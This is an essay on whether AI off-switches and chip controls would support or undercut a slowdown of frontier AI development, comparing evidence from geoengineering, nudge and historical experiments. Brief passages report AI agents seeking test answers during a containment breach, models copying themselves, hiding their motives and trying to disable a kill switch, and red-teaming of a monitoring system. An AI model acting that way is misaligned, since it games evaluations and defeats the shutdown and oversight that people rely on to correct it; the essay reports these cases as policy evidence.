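Licensed chips might help a slowdown most by letting rivals check on each other. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) argues that they would give countries and companies more confidence that others were complying, and so more reason to cooperate. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes here in a personal capacity, explains why that confidence could matter so much. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Carlsmith argues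 that a race to superintelligence may be different, because a country that races while its rival holds back endangers itself.

In Carlsmith's example, the risk of extinction is 50% if a country builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. To see what the country should do, suppose it values extinction at 0, a world it leads at 1, a world its rival leads at 0.5, and a shared world at 0.75. If both race, each is equally likely to win.

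| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Country holds back | 0.9 × 0.75 = 0.675 | 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 |
| Country races | 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 | (0.5 + 0.2) ÷ 2 = 0.35 |

On these invented values, the country should hold back if it thinks there is more than about a 46% chance that its rival will too. A monitoring system that raised that estimate from 30% to 60% would make holding back the better choice, even if the country's view of the danger stayed the same. Carlsmith notes that a government that doesn't believe in the danger may race anyway.

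### What a switch for one model leaves out

A switch that a company uses to stop its own running model provides almost none of this.

| What a global halt needs | Switch for one running model | Licensed chips |
|---|---|---|
| A way to stop a developer's running model | Yes | Yes |
| A way to stop new training | No | Yes, on licensed chips |
| Knowledge of where the chips are | No | Yes, if governments keep a register |
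| Checks on other countries | No | Partly, with inspections |
| Limits on research into more efficient training | No | No |
| Governments willing to order a halt | No | No |

A shutdown law could supply some legal authority for slowing AI. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a "slow down" as well as a shutdown, but a slow-down order would throttle a particular AI system rather than slow the training of new ones.

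A slowdown within one country may not need an off-switch. *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argues that the US government could make its own companies pace development with "essentially no further preparation". The simplest rule would require companies to use all their computing power to serve outside customers, leaving none for training. A milder rule might reserve 70% for customers and 25% for safety research that the company has to publish. Auditors inside the companies would check compliance. The group says preparation would make pacing cheaper and more effective, but much of that preparation consists of training auditors and learning to measure what models can do. Off-switches would therefore help most with an international pause, where no government can simply send auditors into its rivals' companies.

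### Winning over people who don't want a pause

In April 2026, a Fox Business interviewer asked President Trump whether AI needed safeguards or a kill switch, and he replied that "there should be". In *FLI's President and CEO on Trump's support for an AI 'kill switch'* (2026), Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute (FLI), called Trump "exactly right" and said that control over superhuman AI would have to include the hardware. He compared this to the security features that let people shut down an iPhone remotely, and said FLI had built a prototype. In the same statement, he said that FLI believes nobody should build highly superhuman AI.

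FLI has openly held that position for some time. More than 50,000 people signed FLI's open letter calling for a prohibition on superintelligence, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*. FLI can consistently oppose building superintelligence and still want off-switches in case someone builds it. But Aguirre also called hardware control "entirely feasible", and a president who wants AI to advance quickly could quote that remark without the rest.

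Polling suggests that an off-switch could attract a much larger coalition than a ban. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a June 2026 survey of 1,007 likely US voters. 86% agreed that the most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed off-switch, and 82% agreed that companies should not build smarter-than-human AI until they can demonstrate control. These figures imply that at least 68% agreed with both, so many voters who want a switch would apparently also accept a conditional delay.

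However, that delay is conditional on control, and a company could present a working off-switch as proof of control. Support for a stricter delay also depended on the alternative. When the survey offered a choice between no regulation and a temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's, 63% chose the ban and 17% chose no regulation. When the alternative was mandatory safety standards, only 21% chose the ban and 66% chose the standards. Similarly, support for banning local data centres fell from 57% to 38% when the alternative included rules on AI, though those rules also covered job protection. Voters who prefer a ban to no regulation may not prefer it to an off-switch, but the survey did not test how an off-switch would affect support for a ban.

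The coalition behind the AI Kill Switch Act has the same weakness. In the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), Connor Leahy of ControlAI, a group that campaigns against superintelligence, calls the bill a step in the right direction and says more work is needed. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network supports it as "the braking system that lets American AI accelerate". Both support the bill, but Beall's reason for supporting it is also a reason to oppose the next step Leahy wants.

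### Whether talk of a switch makes the danger vivid

To argue for an off-switch, a politician has to describe what could go wrong. Lieu (2026), in *AI is already too powerful*, begins with the Hugging Face breach, in which OpenAI's agents were looking for the answers to a test, and says their lack of malice should frighten readers more. He adds that if he sent his son out with $4 for milk and it cost $5, the boy would come home without it, but an AI agent fixed on its goal might rob a bank. News coverage of a bill can also tell the public about the dangers. Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* reported that researchers had already caught models copying themselves, hiding their motives and trying to disable a switch.

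Vivid descriptions of danger need not build support for slowing. Lieu's article ends with a call for a kill switch and the remark that brakes "let cars go fast". Talk of a switch can also calm people. Axios quotes Trump saying of dangerous robots that we "always have something to stop them. We'll have a little gear. Boom." A voter who heard only that remark would hear about a remedy but learn very little about the risk.

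### What a failed test proves

The Hugging Face breach, a failure of containment, moved at least one prominent commentator towards supporting a slowdown. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that forcing companies to slow down would have been premature before the breach. Afterwards, Mowshowitz thought OpenAI in particular might need to stop and fix severe problems with its models. Lieu concluded from the same breach that the country needed another safeguard.

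One failed test can quickly change an open-minded observer's view. Suppose a legislator thinks a switch is equally likely to be good, failing 1% of tests, or bad, failing 30%. After one failure, the chance that it is bad rises from 50% to 97%. After one success it falls to 41%, and after ten successes in a row to 3%.

The legislator can't expect testing to make the switch look worse, because their estimate, averaged over the possible results of the next test, is still 50%. So testing helps the case for slowing mainly where people already trust a switch too much. A bad switch will probably pass any single test, but a long enough series of tests is very likely to lower its reputation. If the switch is good, testing will weaken the case for slowing, and it should, as far as loss of control is concerned.

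Companies can also treat a failure as a fault to repair. According to Axios, the research organisation METR spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring system and found several unknown weaknesses, some of which have since been patched. Finding and patching weaknesses is a good reason to test, but it does not by itself delay the next model.

### An option that nobody uses

CNAS wrote that governments could require its chip features and "need not" use them immediately. *Pacing the Frontier* likewise asks for tools to slow AI if that ever becomes necessary (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Politicians can easily agree to such proposals because the difficult decision comes later, but that decision may never come. MIRI's Malo Bourgon told Canadian members of parliament that the world lacks the political will for a halt (testimony published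 by openparliament.ca). Carlsmith calls political will the first and most central bottleneck.

Opponents of regulation can use the language of options too. In finance, a real option is the right, but not the obligation, to make an investment later, and it is often worth waiting for more information before using it. *The value of waiting*, from the free-market think tank AEI, applies this idea to AI laws and argues that waiting is often the best response to fast-moving technology. If a government could halt AI at any time, the same argument would favor letting development continue until the danger was clear.

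But an option to halt can expire. Once developers can train dangerous models on a few untracked chips, or once such models have spread widely, closing the large data centres will achieve much less. Barnett and Scher want researchers to identify these points of no return in advance, because humanity loses if it halts too late. A government that doesn't know when its option to halt will expire has a weaker case for waiting than an investor who knows an option's expiry date.

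Preparing the machinery for a halt to AI development could make a successful halt more likely even if it made governments much less likely to order one. As a rough illustration, suppose there is a 30% chance that governments will order a global halt in time, and that the halt would work 20% of the time without preparation and 70% of the time with it. Preparation then raises the chance of a successful halt from 6% to 21%. If it also made governments so complacent that the chance of an order fell to 10%, the chance of a successful halt would be 7%, still slightly higher than without preparation.

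A switch for one model has no such margin, because it leaves the chance that a halt would work if ordered at 20%. If complacency lowers the chance of an order from 30% to 25%, the chance of a successful halt falls from 6% to 5%. The switch may still be worth having for the accidents it stops.

### When a switch and a slowdown support each other

An off-switch helps a slowdown most if both depend on the same equipment and staff. Auditors who check that a company can stop its models could also check how much computing power it spends on training. The CNAS chip design would also let a company prove the size of a training run without revealing the model. A stop button in the company's control room would not help with either task.

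Governments can also decide in advance what would trigger a slowdown, which makes it harder to keep postponing one. The AI Futures Project suggests having independent assessors estimate the existential risk each company creates, and requiring each company to stay below a limit such as 1% a month. Three companies at that limit would together create a risk of about 40% over 17 months. The group admits that this is enormous by the standards of aviation, but in its example, development at full speed carries a 75% risk. A simpler rule would let companies use only models at least nine months old for AI research. This rule needs no estimate of risk, so companies would have less room to dispute whether they had broken it.

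Test results should have consequences as well as being published. FLI wants developers to test their off-switches regularly and under varied conditions. If a company that failed a test were also barred from training a more powerful model until it passed, the testing requirement would act as a conditional pause. Carlsmith favours restraint at each new level of capability over a single long pause. Companies' responsible scaling policies promise much the same thing, and regular switch tests would fit that design well.

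Someone must also be willing to order the slowdown and be trustworthy enough to hold that power. Whoever could stop most of the world's AI chips could use that ability to threaten a rival country or a political opponent. Carlsmith worries that international restraint could concentrate power like this, and that a badly run attempt could provoke a backlash without making anyone safer. Barnett and Scher think a treaty with the same rules for every country would reduce the risk of abuse. However, ordering a halt would then take longer because more governments would have to agree, unless they had already decided what would trigger one.

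## Experiments on technical fixes and support for restraint

The arguments for and against off-switches both rely on guesses about how people react to hearing that a danger has a technical fix. Climate researchers have tested that reaction for more than a decade. Governments can limit climate change by cutting emissions, which is costly, and they may one day have technical options as well. Solar geoengineering would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight, for instance with particles released into the upper atmosphere, and carbon dioxide removal would take the gas out of the air.

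Solar geoengineering is a close parallel to an AI off-switch because both would leave part of the problem in place. Geoengineering would do nothing about the carbon that makes the oceans more acidic, much as an off-switch would do nothing about job losses. Climate researchers call their worry "moral hazard" or "mitigation deterrence" (mitigation means cutting emissions). They have mostly tested political crowding-out.

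### What people do after reading about geoengineering

In *Geoengineering and Climate Change Polarization*, Kahan, Jenkins-Smith and colleagues (2015) divided about 3,000 people, half of them American and half English, into three groups. One group read a news story in which scientists called for investment in geoengineering, a second read that the scientists wanted stricter emission limits, and a control group read about paying for traffic lights. All three groups then read an article with bad news about how long carbon dioxide stays in the air.

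An earlier version of the paper, *Geoengineering and the Science Communication Environment*, reports that people who had read about geoengineering were slightly more concerned about climate change than the control group, by 0.13 standard deviations. A standard deviation measures how widely answers spread, and researchers usually call a difference of 0.2 small. People with opposing cultural values disagreed less about whether to believe the article after reading about geoengineering than after reading the story about emission limits, but no less than in the control group.

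Skuce (2015), in *Does providing information on geoengineering reduce climate polarization?*, objects that the experiment rested on a wrong premise. The paper describes geoengineering as a supplement to emission limits, but the news story presented it as a more effective alternative to stricter ones. The experiment also measured concern about the climate rather than support for emission cuts, and people can worry more about warming and still prefer the fix that scientists have just recommended.

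Merk, Pönitzsch and Rehdanz (2015), in *Knowledge about aerosol injection does not reduce individual mitigation efforts*, gave 658 Germans €10 each to keep or spend on carbon offsets, at €1 for every 50 kg of carbon dioxide. People who had read only about climate change bought 4.0 offsets on average, and people who had also read about solar geoengineering bought 4.6.

That difference could be due to chance. It became statistically significant, at about 0.8 offsets, only after Merk and colleagues adjusted for other factors, such as whether people felt a moral duty to help. They asked about these factors after people had read the text. If the text influenced the answers, the adjustment could bias the result. They also excluded nearly half of the 1,262 people who finished the experiment, mostly for going too fast to have read the material. The safer conclusion is that learning about geoengineering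 didn't make people spend less on the climate.

Within the group, even people who thought geoengineering would work did not buy fewer offsets. Those who bought more either thought it would be largely ineffective or felt unable to judge. Merk and colleagues suggest that these people saw geoengineering as a threat and wanted to make its use less likely.

### Larger and stricter tests

Other early results conflicted. *Moral hazards and solar radiation management* (Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo, 2024) cites an American study in which information about solar geoengineering raised support for a carbon tax, and another that found no effect on willingness to pay taxes. Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo suspect that differences in method partly explain the conflict. In many of the studies, for example, participants could tell that the researchers were interested in climate change and may have adjusted their answers.

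Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo had each of 2,284 American participants read about solar geoengineering, ordinary emission cuts or, instead of a climate topic, racism. They hid the experiment's purpose by adding texts on abortion and gene editing. Participants could then donate up to 30 pence they had earned in the experiment, click on real petitions and state their views on a carbon tax.

Reading about geoengineering made no clear difference to donations, petition clicks or support for a carbon tax. In the geoengineering group, 15.4% gave to a climate charity, compared with 14.8% of those who had read nothing about the climate. The shares who clicked on a climate petition were 15.3% and 15.8%, respectively. On a five-point scale, support for a carbon tax averaged 3.71 in the geoengineering group and 3.80 among those who had read nothing about the climate, a gap that could be due to chance.

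Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo conclude that there is no detectable moral hazard. The likely effect on the share of people who donated ranges from a fall of 3 percentage points to a rise of 4. Because few people donated, a 3-point fall would mean losing nearly a fifth of donors. For support for the carbon tax, the likely effect ranges from a fall of 0.18 points to a rise of 0.01. The experiment rules out a large effect, but a small drop in support for the tax remains quite possible.

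In the biggest experiment, Merk and Wagner tested messages from a large American environmental charity on about 340,000 people on Facebook. Mentioning solar geoengineering or carbon removal made people neither more nor less likely to support the charity than an ordinary climate message did, except when the content or the messenger was extreme.

In April 2024, researchers showed 2,509 Americans either a balanced description of solar geoengineering, a message about cutting emissions, both or neither. They then asked them about eight climate policies, including a carbon tax and stricter fuel standards. No message significantly changed average support for the policies. But people who read about geoengineering became less confident (by 0.14 standard deviations) that technology could solve global warming without large emission cuts. They also agreed more strongly (by 0.20 standard deviations) that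 failing to cut emissions now would probably mean using unproven and harmful technologies later.

These shifts run against the crowding-out argument, because they show people thinking that a technical fix makes restraint more important. But they did not lead to much more support for restraint. Among people who started with little or no concern about warming, support for the policies rose by about 0.12 standard deviations, but the researchers couldn't be sure that this group differed from everyone else. If the difference is real, it fits the hope that talk of an off-switch could make people who are relaxed about AI take the danger more seriously.

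### Complete fixes and partial ones

Most of the experiments that do find less support for emission cuts describe the fix as very effective. Raimi, Maki and colleagues (2019), in *Framing of Geoengineering Affects Support for Climate Change Mitigation*, gave Americans different descriptions of geoengineering. Readers worried less about climate change and supported emission cuts less when the text presented geoengineering as a major solution that would leave little else to do. Describing it as a partial solution was less likely to have this effect.

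Raimi and colleagues also found that describing geoengineering as disastrous reduced support for emission cuts. This counts against Merk and colleagues' explanation of their own result, that a frightening remedy drives people towards restraint. A sufficiently bleak text may make people feel that nothing will help, but this is speculation. Whatever the reason, campaigners who want a slowdown can't assume that frightening people about off-switches would produce one.

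The economist Gernot Wagner, who ran the Facebook experiment with Christine Merk, makes a similar distinction between extreme and moderate messages. In Anthropocene Magazine's *Does discussing geoengineering derail climate action?* (2024), he says that researchers can produce moral hazard or its opposite if they "dial up things to 1,000", but that sensible descriptions produce neither.

Results for carbon removal depend on which part of the effect researchers measure. In a survey of 984 American adults, reading about carbon removal in general, or about machines that capture carbon from the air, made climate change seem less threatening. People who saw less of a threat supported emission cuts less, and this pattern was stronger among conservatives. Reading about planting forests didn't have this effect, and it increased conservatives' support for cuts.

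An indirect effect of this kind is only part of the total effect. Suppose reading about carbon removal lowers perceived threat by 0.2 points, and each point of perceived threat adds half a point of support. The indirect effect is then a loss of 0.1 points of support. If the text also raises support by 0.1 points in some other way, perhaps by making the problem seem solvable, total support doesn't change. In the survey, positive direct effects cancelled part of the loss in some cases.

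Some of the same researchers later ran two more experiments, which varied whether people also read about heat waves, floods and other effects of climate change. *U-M study finds discussing carbon dioxide removal does not limit climate policy*, from CLOSUP, a policy centre at the University of Michigan, describes the results as mixed despite its reassuring headline. Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo count this work as finding no moral hazard.

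A politician who says that someone can always pull the plug on AI presents a major solution, while a company that publishes how often its off-switch fails presents a partial one. This evidence suggests that the politician's message is much more likely to weaken support for a slowdown. That message is also shorter and easier to remember, but the experiments don't show which message most voters would hear.

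### A cheap remedy next to a costly one

In six experiments, three behavioural scientists asked Americans to choose policies rather than read about a technology. One policy was a carbon tax of $40 a ton. The other was a cheaper "nudge" that would put households on a renewable energy plan unless they opted out. Some people were offered only the tax, while others could adopt the tax, the nudge, both or neither.

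Participants could choose both the nudge and the tax, yet the nudge usually lowered support for the tax. Some experiments used pensions instead, with automatic enrolment in a workplace savings plan as the nudge and a larger social security tax as the costly policy. The later experiments compared people who considered the tax first with people who considered the nudge first.

| Participants | Costly policy | Nudge | Support for the tax alone or first | Support with the nudge available or first |
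|---|---|---|---|---|
| 201 adults | Carbon tax | Green energy | 70% | 55% |
| 401 adults | Carbon tax | Green energy | 72% | 63% |
| 399 adults, told more about the tax's costs | Carbon tax | Green energy | 46% | 38% |
| About 400 adults, told more about the tax's costs | Carbon tax | Green energy | 45% | 26% |
| About 400 adults, told more about the tax's costs | Carbon tax | Pension saving | 44% | 44% |
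| 409 adults | Carbon tax | Green energy | 61% | 43% |
| 401 adults | Social security tax | Pension saving | 59% | 41% |
| 321 graduates of a public policy school | Carbon tax | Green energy | 76% | 59% |
| 320 graduates of a public policy school | Social security tax | Pension saving | 64% | 54% |

Taken individually, three of these drops (72% to 63%, 46% to 38% and 64% to 54%) could be due to chance. Pooling the environmental experiments gives a clear average effect of 0.3 standard deviations, larger than any effect in the studies of balanced geoengineering texts.

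Support for the carbon tax fell only when the nudge addressed the same problem. The pension nudge had no effect on it, so people weren't simply reluctant to adopt two policies. Considering the tax first did not reduce support for the green energy nudge, which averaged 86% in either order. If AI policy works the same way, debating a kill switch before a slowdown could reduce a legislature's support for the slowdown, while the reverse order would have little effect on support for the kill switch.

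People seem to have overestimated the nudge. On average they rated it at least as effective as the carbon tax, although the tax would cut emissions far more. The policy school graduates, more than half of whom had influenced public policy in their jobs, made the same mistake.

The last experiment, with 757 people, tested ways to remove the effect. Support for the tax was 70% when people considered it first and 60% when they considered the nudge first, a gap that could be due to chance. Support for the tax was 72% when people also learned that the nudge would make little difference to total emissions, and 73% when they learned instead that the government could use the revenue to lower other taxes. Support for the nudge stayed at around 80% throughout.

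This finding is useful for anyone who wants both an off-switch and a slowdown. Telling people how little the cheap remedy would achieve preserved support for the costly one without reducing support for the cheap one. The equivalent for AI would be to say, whenever a kill switch is discussed, that it can't shut down stolen copies of a model or give researchers more time. A cheaper slowdown might also help. For instance, the AI Futures Project's rule that companies must use their computing power for customers would let them keep selling today's models.

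Two differences help explain why a nudge reduced support for restraint when solar geoengineering mostly did not. First, the nudge sounded harmless and almost free, while releasing chemicals into the upper atmosphere sounds dangerous and made many people more worried about the climate. Second, people in the nudge experiments were choosing which policies to adopt, so they had to consider the cost of the tax. In the geoengineering studies, people usually learned about the technology without having to decide whether to use it.

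An off-switch resembles the nudge on both counts. It costs the average voter nothing, hardly anyone finds it frightening in itself, and legislators can pass it as a bill. The geoengineering results are therefore probably too reassuring as a guide to AI. As with geoengineering, though, merely proposing an off-switch may alarm people.

### When companies act first

Companies can also offer a milder remedy. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2017), in *Does private regulation preempt public regulation?*, told voters, environmental activists and government officials about companies' voluntary environmental programmes. Fairly modest programmes dissuaded all three groups from seeking much stricter government rules. The effect on activists is the most surprising, because they might have been expected to dismiss such programmes as token gestures.

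Malhotra and colleagues found the effect only when nearly all the companies in an industry had joined. This makes sense if people care about the companies that stay out, since one heavy polluter can undo much of what the others achieve.

Only a few companies build frontier models, and the four biggest have already jointly endorsed a slower pace, so they could reach that level of participation more easily than an industry with thousands of firms. If they all announced off-switches as well, legislators might feel that the industry had dealt with the danger. Developers of open-weight models would be the obvious holdouts, and advocates of stricter rules could point to them.

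Companies may intend this effect. In an article for Stanford's business school (Stanford GSB, 2019), Neil Malhotra explains that firms may do more than the law requires to signal that burdensome regulation is unnecessary. One of his examples is the stock market circuit breaker, a kind of off-switch that halts trading when prices fall sharply and might prevent a tax. The experiments did not test circuit breakers.

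### The missing experiment on AI

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that tells people about an AI off-switch and then measures their support for regulation or a pause. The closest evidence is the AI Policy Institute's survey, in which far fewer voters chose a temporary ban when the alternative was safety standards than when it was no regulation. But voters had to pick one option, so the result doesn't establish crowding-out, which would mean giving up the ban even when they could have both.

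Researchers could fill the gap by adapting the nudge experiments, randomly dividing people into four groups. The first would read nothing about off-switches, the second an honest account of one, the third a claim that it always works, and the fourth the honest account plus news of a failed drill. Everyone would then say whether they supported a kill-switch law, a conditional pause, both or neither. Comparing the second and third groups would separate the effect of reasonable reassurance from that of exaggeration.

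Such an experiment would need to be fairly large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in support from 70% to 55%, researchers need about 160 people in each group. For a fall from 60% to 55%, they need about 1,500. A small study that found no effect would therefore not rule out a five-point shift, which could decide a close vote.

### From climate to AI

Almost all of these experiments measure what people say, or what they do with a few pence or euros, shortly after reading a single text. Voters, by contrast, weigh AI against everything else they care about and have heard many messages over several years. A single text may understate the effect of an off-switch that stays in the news without any disaster. It may also overstate the effect, since people who first meet an issue in a survey often have no firm opinion to defend. For example, before the 2024 survey, only about a fifth of Americans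 seem to have recognised solar geoengineering as something experts take seriously.

In the experiment with the largest drop, support for the carbon tax was 42% lower when the green energy nudge was available. If an off-switch reduced the chance of a slowdown by the same proportion, the chance in the earlier example would fall from 40% to about 23%. The switch would still lower the risk of catastrophe as long as it worked more than about 17% of the time. But changes in political support rarely produce proportional changes in policy, so the real effect could be much larger or smaller.

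Experiments on ordinary people can also miss the most important influence on policy, which is how policymakers and interest groups respond. Merk and colleagues point out that their results don't show how either group would respond to geoengineering. Wagner told Anthropocene Magazine that public opinion "matters a lot less than what vested interests want". A government can plan to remove carbon in the future and cut emissions less now, even if no voters change their minds. A company can cite its off-switch in a private meeting with officials to argue against a delay. The results from public policy graduates in the nudge experiments, and from the officials whom Malhotra and colleagues tested, do provide some evidence that expertise doesn't prevent crowding-out.

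Policymakers can also fear crowding-out more than they should. Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo describe a climate-disaster game by Andrews, Delton and Kline (2022) in which participants played citizens or policymakers. The citizens did not reduce their efforts when geoengineering was available, but the policymakers somewhat expected them to. A similar fear motivates opposition to geoengineering research. Issues in Science and Technology's *Research on Solar Climate Intervention Is the Best Defense Against Moral Hazard* argues that critics who block research increase the risks from both climate change and geoengineering. Opposing work on AI off-switches because it might weaken voters' support for slowing AI could be a similar mistake, particularly if the opponents have no slowdown to offer instead.

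The biggest difference between climate and AI may be how quickly the harm arrives. Warming builds up over decades, so a public that relaxed too much about emissions would see temperatures rise and could change its mind, though it would have lost time. An AI system that escaped human control might do most of its damage within days. Until then, voters might not be able to tell a working off-switch from a faulty one, and no gradual worsening would warn them of their mistake. An off-switch that weakened support for a slowdown even slightly could therefore be dangerous, because a slowdown adopted after the disaster would come too late to prevent it.

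## Historical cases of a technical fix meeting a call for restraint

This section covers four past controversies, over gene splicing, nuclear weapons, cigarettes and the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. In each, some people called for restraint, and others (or sometimes the same people) offered a technical fix. These cases can show what happens when the two compete in politics for years, although each happened only once and usually had several causes.

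### Gene splicing and the pause of 1974

In the early 1970s biologists learned to make recombinant DNA by cutting DNA from different organisms and joining the pieces. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. A colleague telephoned Berg in 1971 to object, and Berg postponed the experiment (Fredrickson, 1991, *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*).

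In July 1974 a committee chaired by Berg asked scientists everywhere to stop two kinds of experiment. One kind could give bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics, and the other used DNA from animal viruses. The pause would last until researchers had better evaluated the hazards "or until adequate methods are developed for preventing their spread". A technical fix could therefore end the pause, but the committee didn't define "adequate".

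About 150 scientists met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, to decide how to resume the paused research. They discussed physical containment, such as secure laboratories. The biologist Sydney Brenner also promoted biological containment, using bacteria and viruses too weak to survive outside the laboratory. On the last morning, Brenner asked for a vote on whether work should proceed with safeguards, adding that "the pause is over". Nearly everyone agreed, and only four or five people opposed the final statement.

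The weakened organisms were still mostly a plan. One group had sketched a safer virus overnight during the meeting, and three months later government advisers were still reviewing a programme to build and test such organisms. But the scientists kept the most dangerous experiments on hold and set stricter containment for riskier work, so they weren't relying entirely on the promised fix.

Some of the pressure to resume had little to do with containment. James Watson, who had joined Berg in calling for the pause, now wanted to end it without the strict rules one working group had proposed. Maxine Singer, another biologist, asked what had changed in six months. Science for the People, an activist group that included geneticists, wanted the moratorium to continue until the public had more say. The meeting never formally discussed the group's letter.

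The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of the research, issued rules in June 1976 that banned some experiments and matched the containment for the rest to their supposed danger. NIH admitted in its *Recombinant DNA Research Guidelines* (1976) that confidence in the rules "rests essentially upon the judgment of scientists", because nobody had much experience. The agency did have a theoretical reason for optimism, since foreign genes usually slow a bacterium's growth. It calculated that a strain that made up 90% of a population but grew 10% more slowly than its rivals would shrink to one in a million after 207 generations, or little more than a week.

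These safeguards didn't end the demand for stricter rules. Time's *Doomsday* reports that the scientists left Asilomar thinking they had calmed the public, but newspapers responded with scare headlines. Members of Congress introduced at least twelve bills between 1976 and 1979, according to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*. The first and mildest bill would mainly have overridden local rules temporarily. Senator Edward Kennedy's would have created a federal commission to license and inspect laboratories and fine scientists up to $10,000 a day, according to Reason's *The Scientists' Faustian Bargain*.

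None of the bills passed. The National Library of Medicine blames divisions in Congress, where some members wanted tough penalties while others trusted scientists or preferred to leave the matter to local governments.

Meanwhile, the research began to look less dangerous. Sullivan's *Legislative the Laboratories* reports that about 50 experts met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, in 1977 and agreed unanimously that gene splicing could not turn K-12, the laboratory strain of *E. coli*, into an epidemic pathogen. Some of their evidence came from tests on human volunteers. Berg had also revised his view of the risks by October 1977, and NIH relaxed its rules in January 1979. Considerable uncertainty remained, though, and the history *Molecular Politics* has a chapter on the politics of assessing the risks.

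This is weak evidence of crowding-out. The NIH rules gave opponents of legislation a useful argument, but the new evidence about K-12 would have weakened the case for a strict law anyway.

The case also provides little evidence about how well containment worked. Gene splicing caused no new epidemic in the next three decades, but if the experiments were harmless, there would have been none even with leaky laboratories. In the foreword to the memoir of Donald Fredrickson, who directed NIH at the time, the bioethicist LeRoy Walters estimates that Asilomar and the rules delayed the research by two or three years at most. Fredrickson adds that the restrictions made it harder to find out how large the risks were. A longer pause might have had the same drawback.

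### Star Wars and the nuclear freeze

Fear of nuclear war grew in the United States in the early 1980s. Randall Forsberg, a defence analyst, had proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union jointly stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. This "freeze" became the aim of a mass movement. In a Newsweek poll of March 1982, 60% of Americans supported it, according to *The SDI* (Santese, 2023). That August, the House of Representatives rejected a non-binding freeze resolution by 204 votes to 202. By November, voters had approved a freeze in nine of the ten states that held referendums.

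President Ronald Reagan opposed the freeze. On 23 March 1983, a week after the House began debating a new freeze resolution, he announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI, or "Star Wars" in the press), a research programme for a shield against nuclear missiles. He invited scientists to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". The shield was never built, but Reagan had promised a complete solution, and in the climate experiments that description was the most likely to reduce support for cutting emissions.

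Historians disagree about how far Reagan meant SDI as an answer to the freeze, but there is good evidence that some of its supporters did. The physicist Edward Teller wrote to Reagan in July 1982 that the technology would be "a uniquely effective reply" to people who wanted a freeze, according to White House files cited in Maar's *A Force to be Reckoned With*. An aide had argued that the administration should co-opt the movement by adopting its language. According to Santese, the historian Frances FitzGerald sees SDI as a rhetorical tool for regaining popularity, reviving Reagan's stalled arms programme and winning over part of the movement.

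Reagan also had other motives. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI)* (2018), his interest in missile defence went back to a meeting with Teller in 1967. Fischer argues in *Nuclear Abolitionism, the Strategic Defense Initiative* that Reagan saw his military build-up and his calls for disarmament as consistent.

His staff were also divided. William Clark, who led the White House effort against the freeze, played devil's advocate when Teller came to promote missile defence in September 1982. Clark's deputy, Robert McFarlane, soon began to favour it. Time's *How Reagan Became a Believer* attributes McFarlane's interest to the freeze movement's progress in Congress, but also to stalled arms talks and fear of a Soviet lead.

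The speech's effect on the freeze is harder to establish than its motive. In May 1983, about six weeks after Reagan spoke, the House passed a freeze resolution, having rejected one the previous summer. Opponents of the freeze had lost seats between the two votes, and the resolution required little of either country, since it left them to decide "when and how" to stop. The following week Congress authorised money for the MX missile. The Senate rejected the freeze in November.

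Gallup last asked about the freeze in September 1984 and then asked about SDI instead, so its polls can't show whether support for the freeze later fell. Reagan won 49 states that November against Walter Mondale, who supported the freeze. Santese concludes that Reagan reassured the public and partly eroded the movement's ability to mobilise people. Maar agrees that SDI did great damage but also blames politicians who diluted the freeze proposal. The movement also suffered after the Soviet Union shot down a Korean airliner in September 1983, which made a deal with Moscow less attractive.

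SDI may therefore have reduced support for a freeze, but perhaps it didn't prevent one, since Reagan opposed a freeze, the Senate voted it down, and the Soviet Union would have had to agree. As the break-even example showed, a fix can do the most harm when restraint would probably have happened without it. But the shield was never built, so it provided no protection to make up for any support the freeze lost.

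Activists also struggled to campaign against SDI. According to Santese, the movement's leaders thought a research project was too abstract to draw people to protests, so they concentrated on existing weapons. A promise of future technology could reassure voters long before anybody could test it. According to ADST, an archive of diplomatic history, some officials also worried about risk compensation, arguing that a country that felt safe behind a shield might be more willing to attack.

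Reassurance in 1984 did not rule out later restraint. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty to eliminate an entire class of nuclear missiles. In *Reagan and Nuclear Disarmament*, Wittner notes that former Soviet leaders deny the common view that American military strength produced such treaties. In *The Surprising Effect of the Nuclear Freeze Movement*, he traces the protests' influence on Reagan's administration back to early 1981.

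### Low-tar cigarettes

Once doctors linked smoking to lung cancer, the obvious form of restraint was to quit. Tobacco companies instead offered filters, and later "light" cigarettes. Tiny holes in the filter let in air that dilutes the smoke, so a smoking machine measures less tar and nicotine.

Unlike smoking machines, people cover the holes with their fingers or lips, inhale more deeply and smoke more cigarettes to get the nicotine they want. *Misperceptions of "light" cigarettes abound* concludes that smokers appear to cancel out any potential benefit this way. According to *The importance of the belief that "light" cigarettes are smoother*, studies have found no difference in lung cancer deaths between smokers of light and regular brands.

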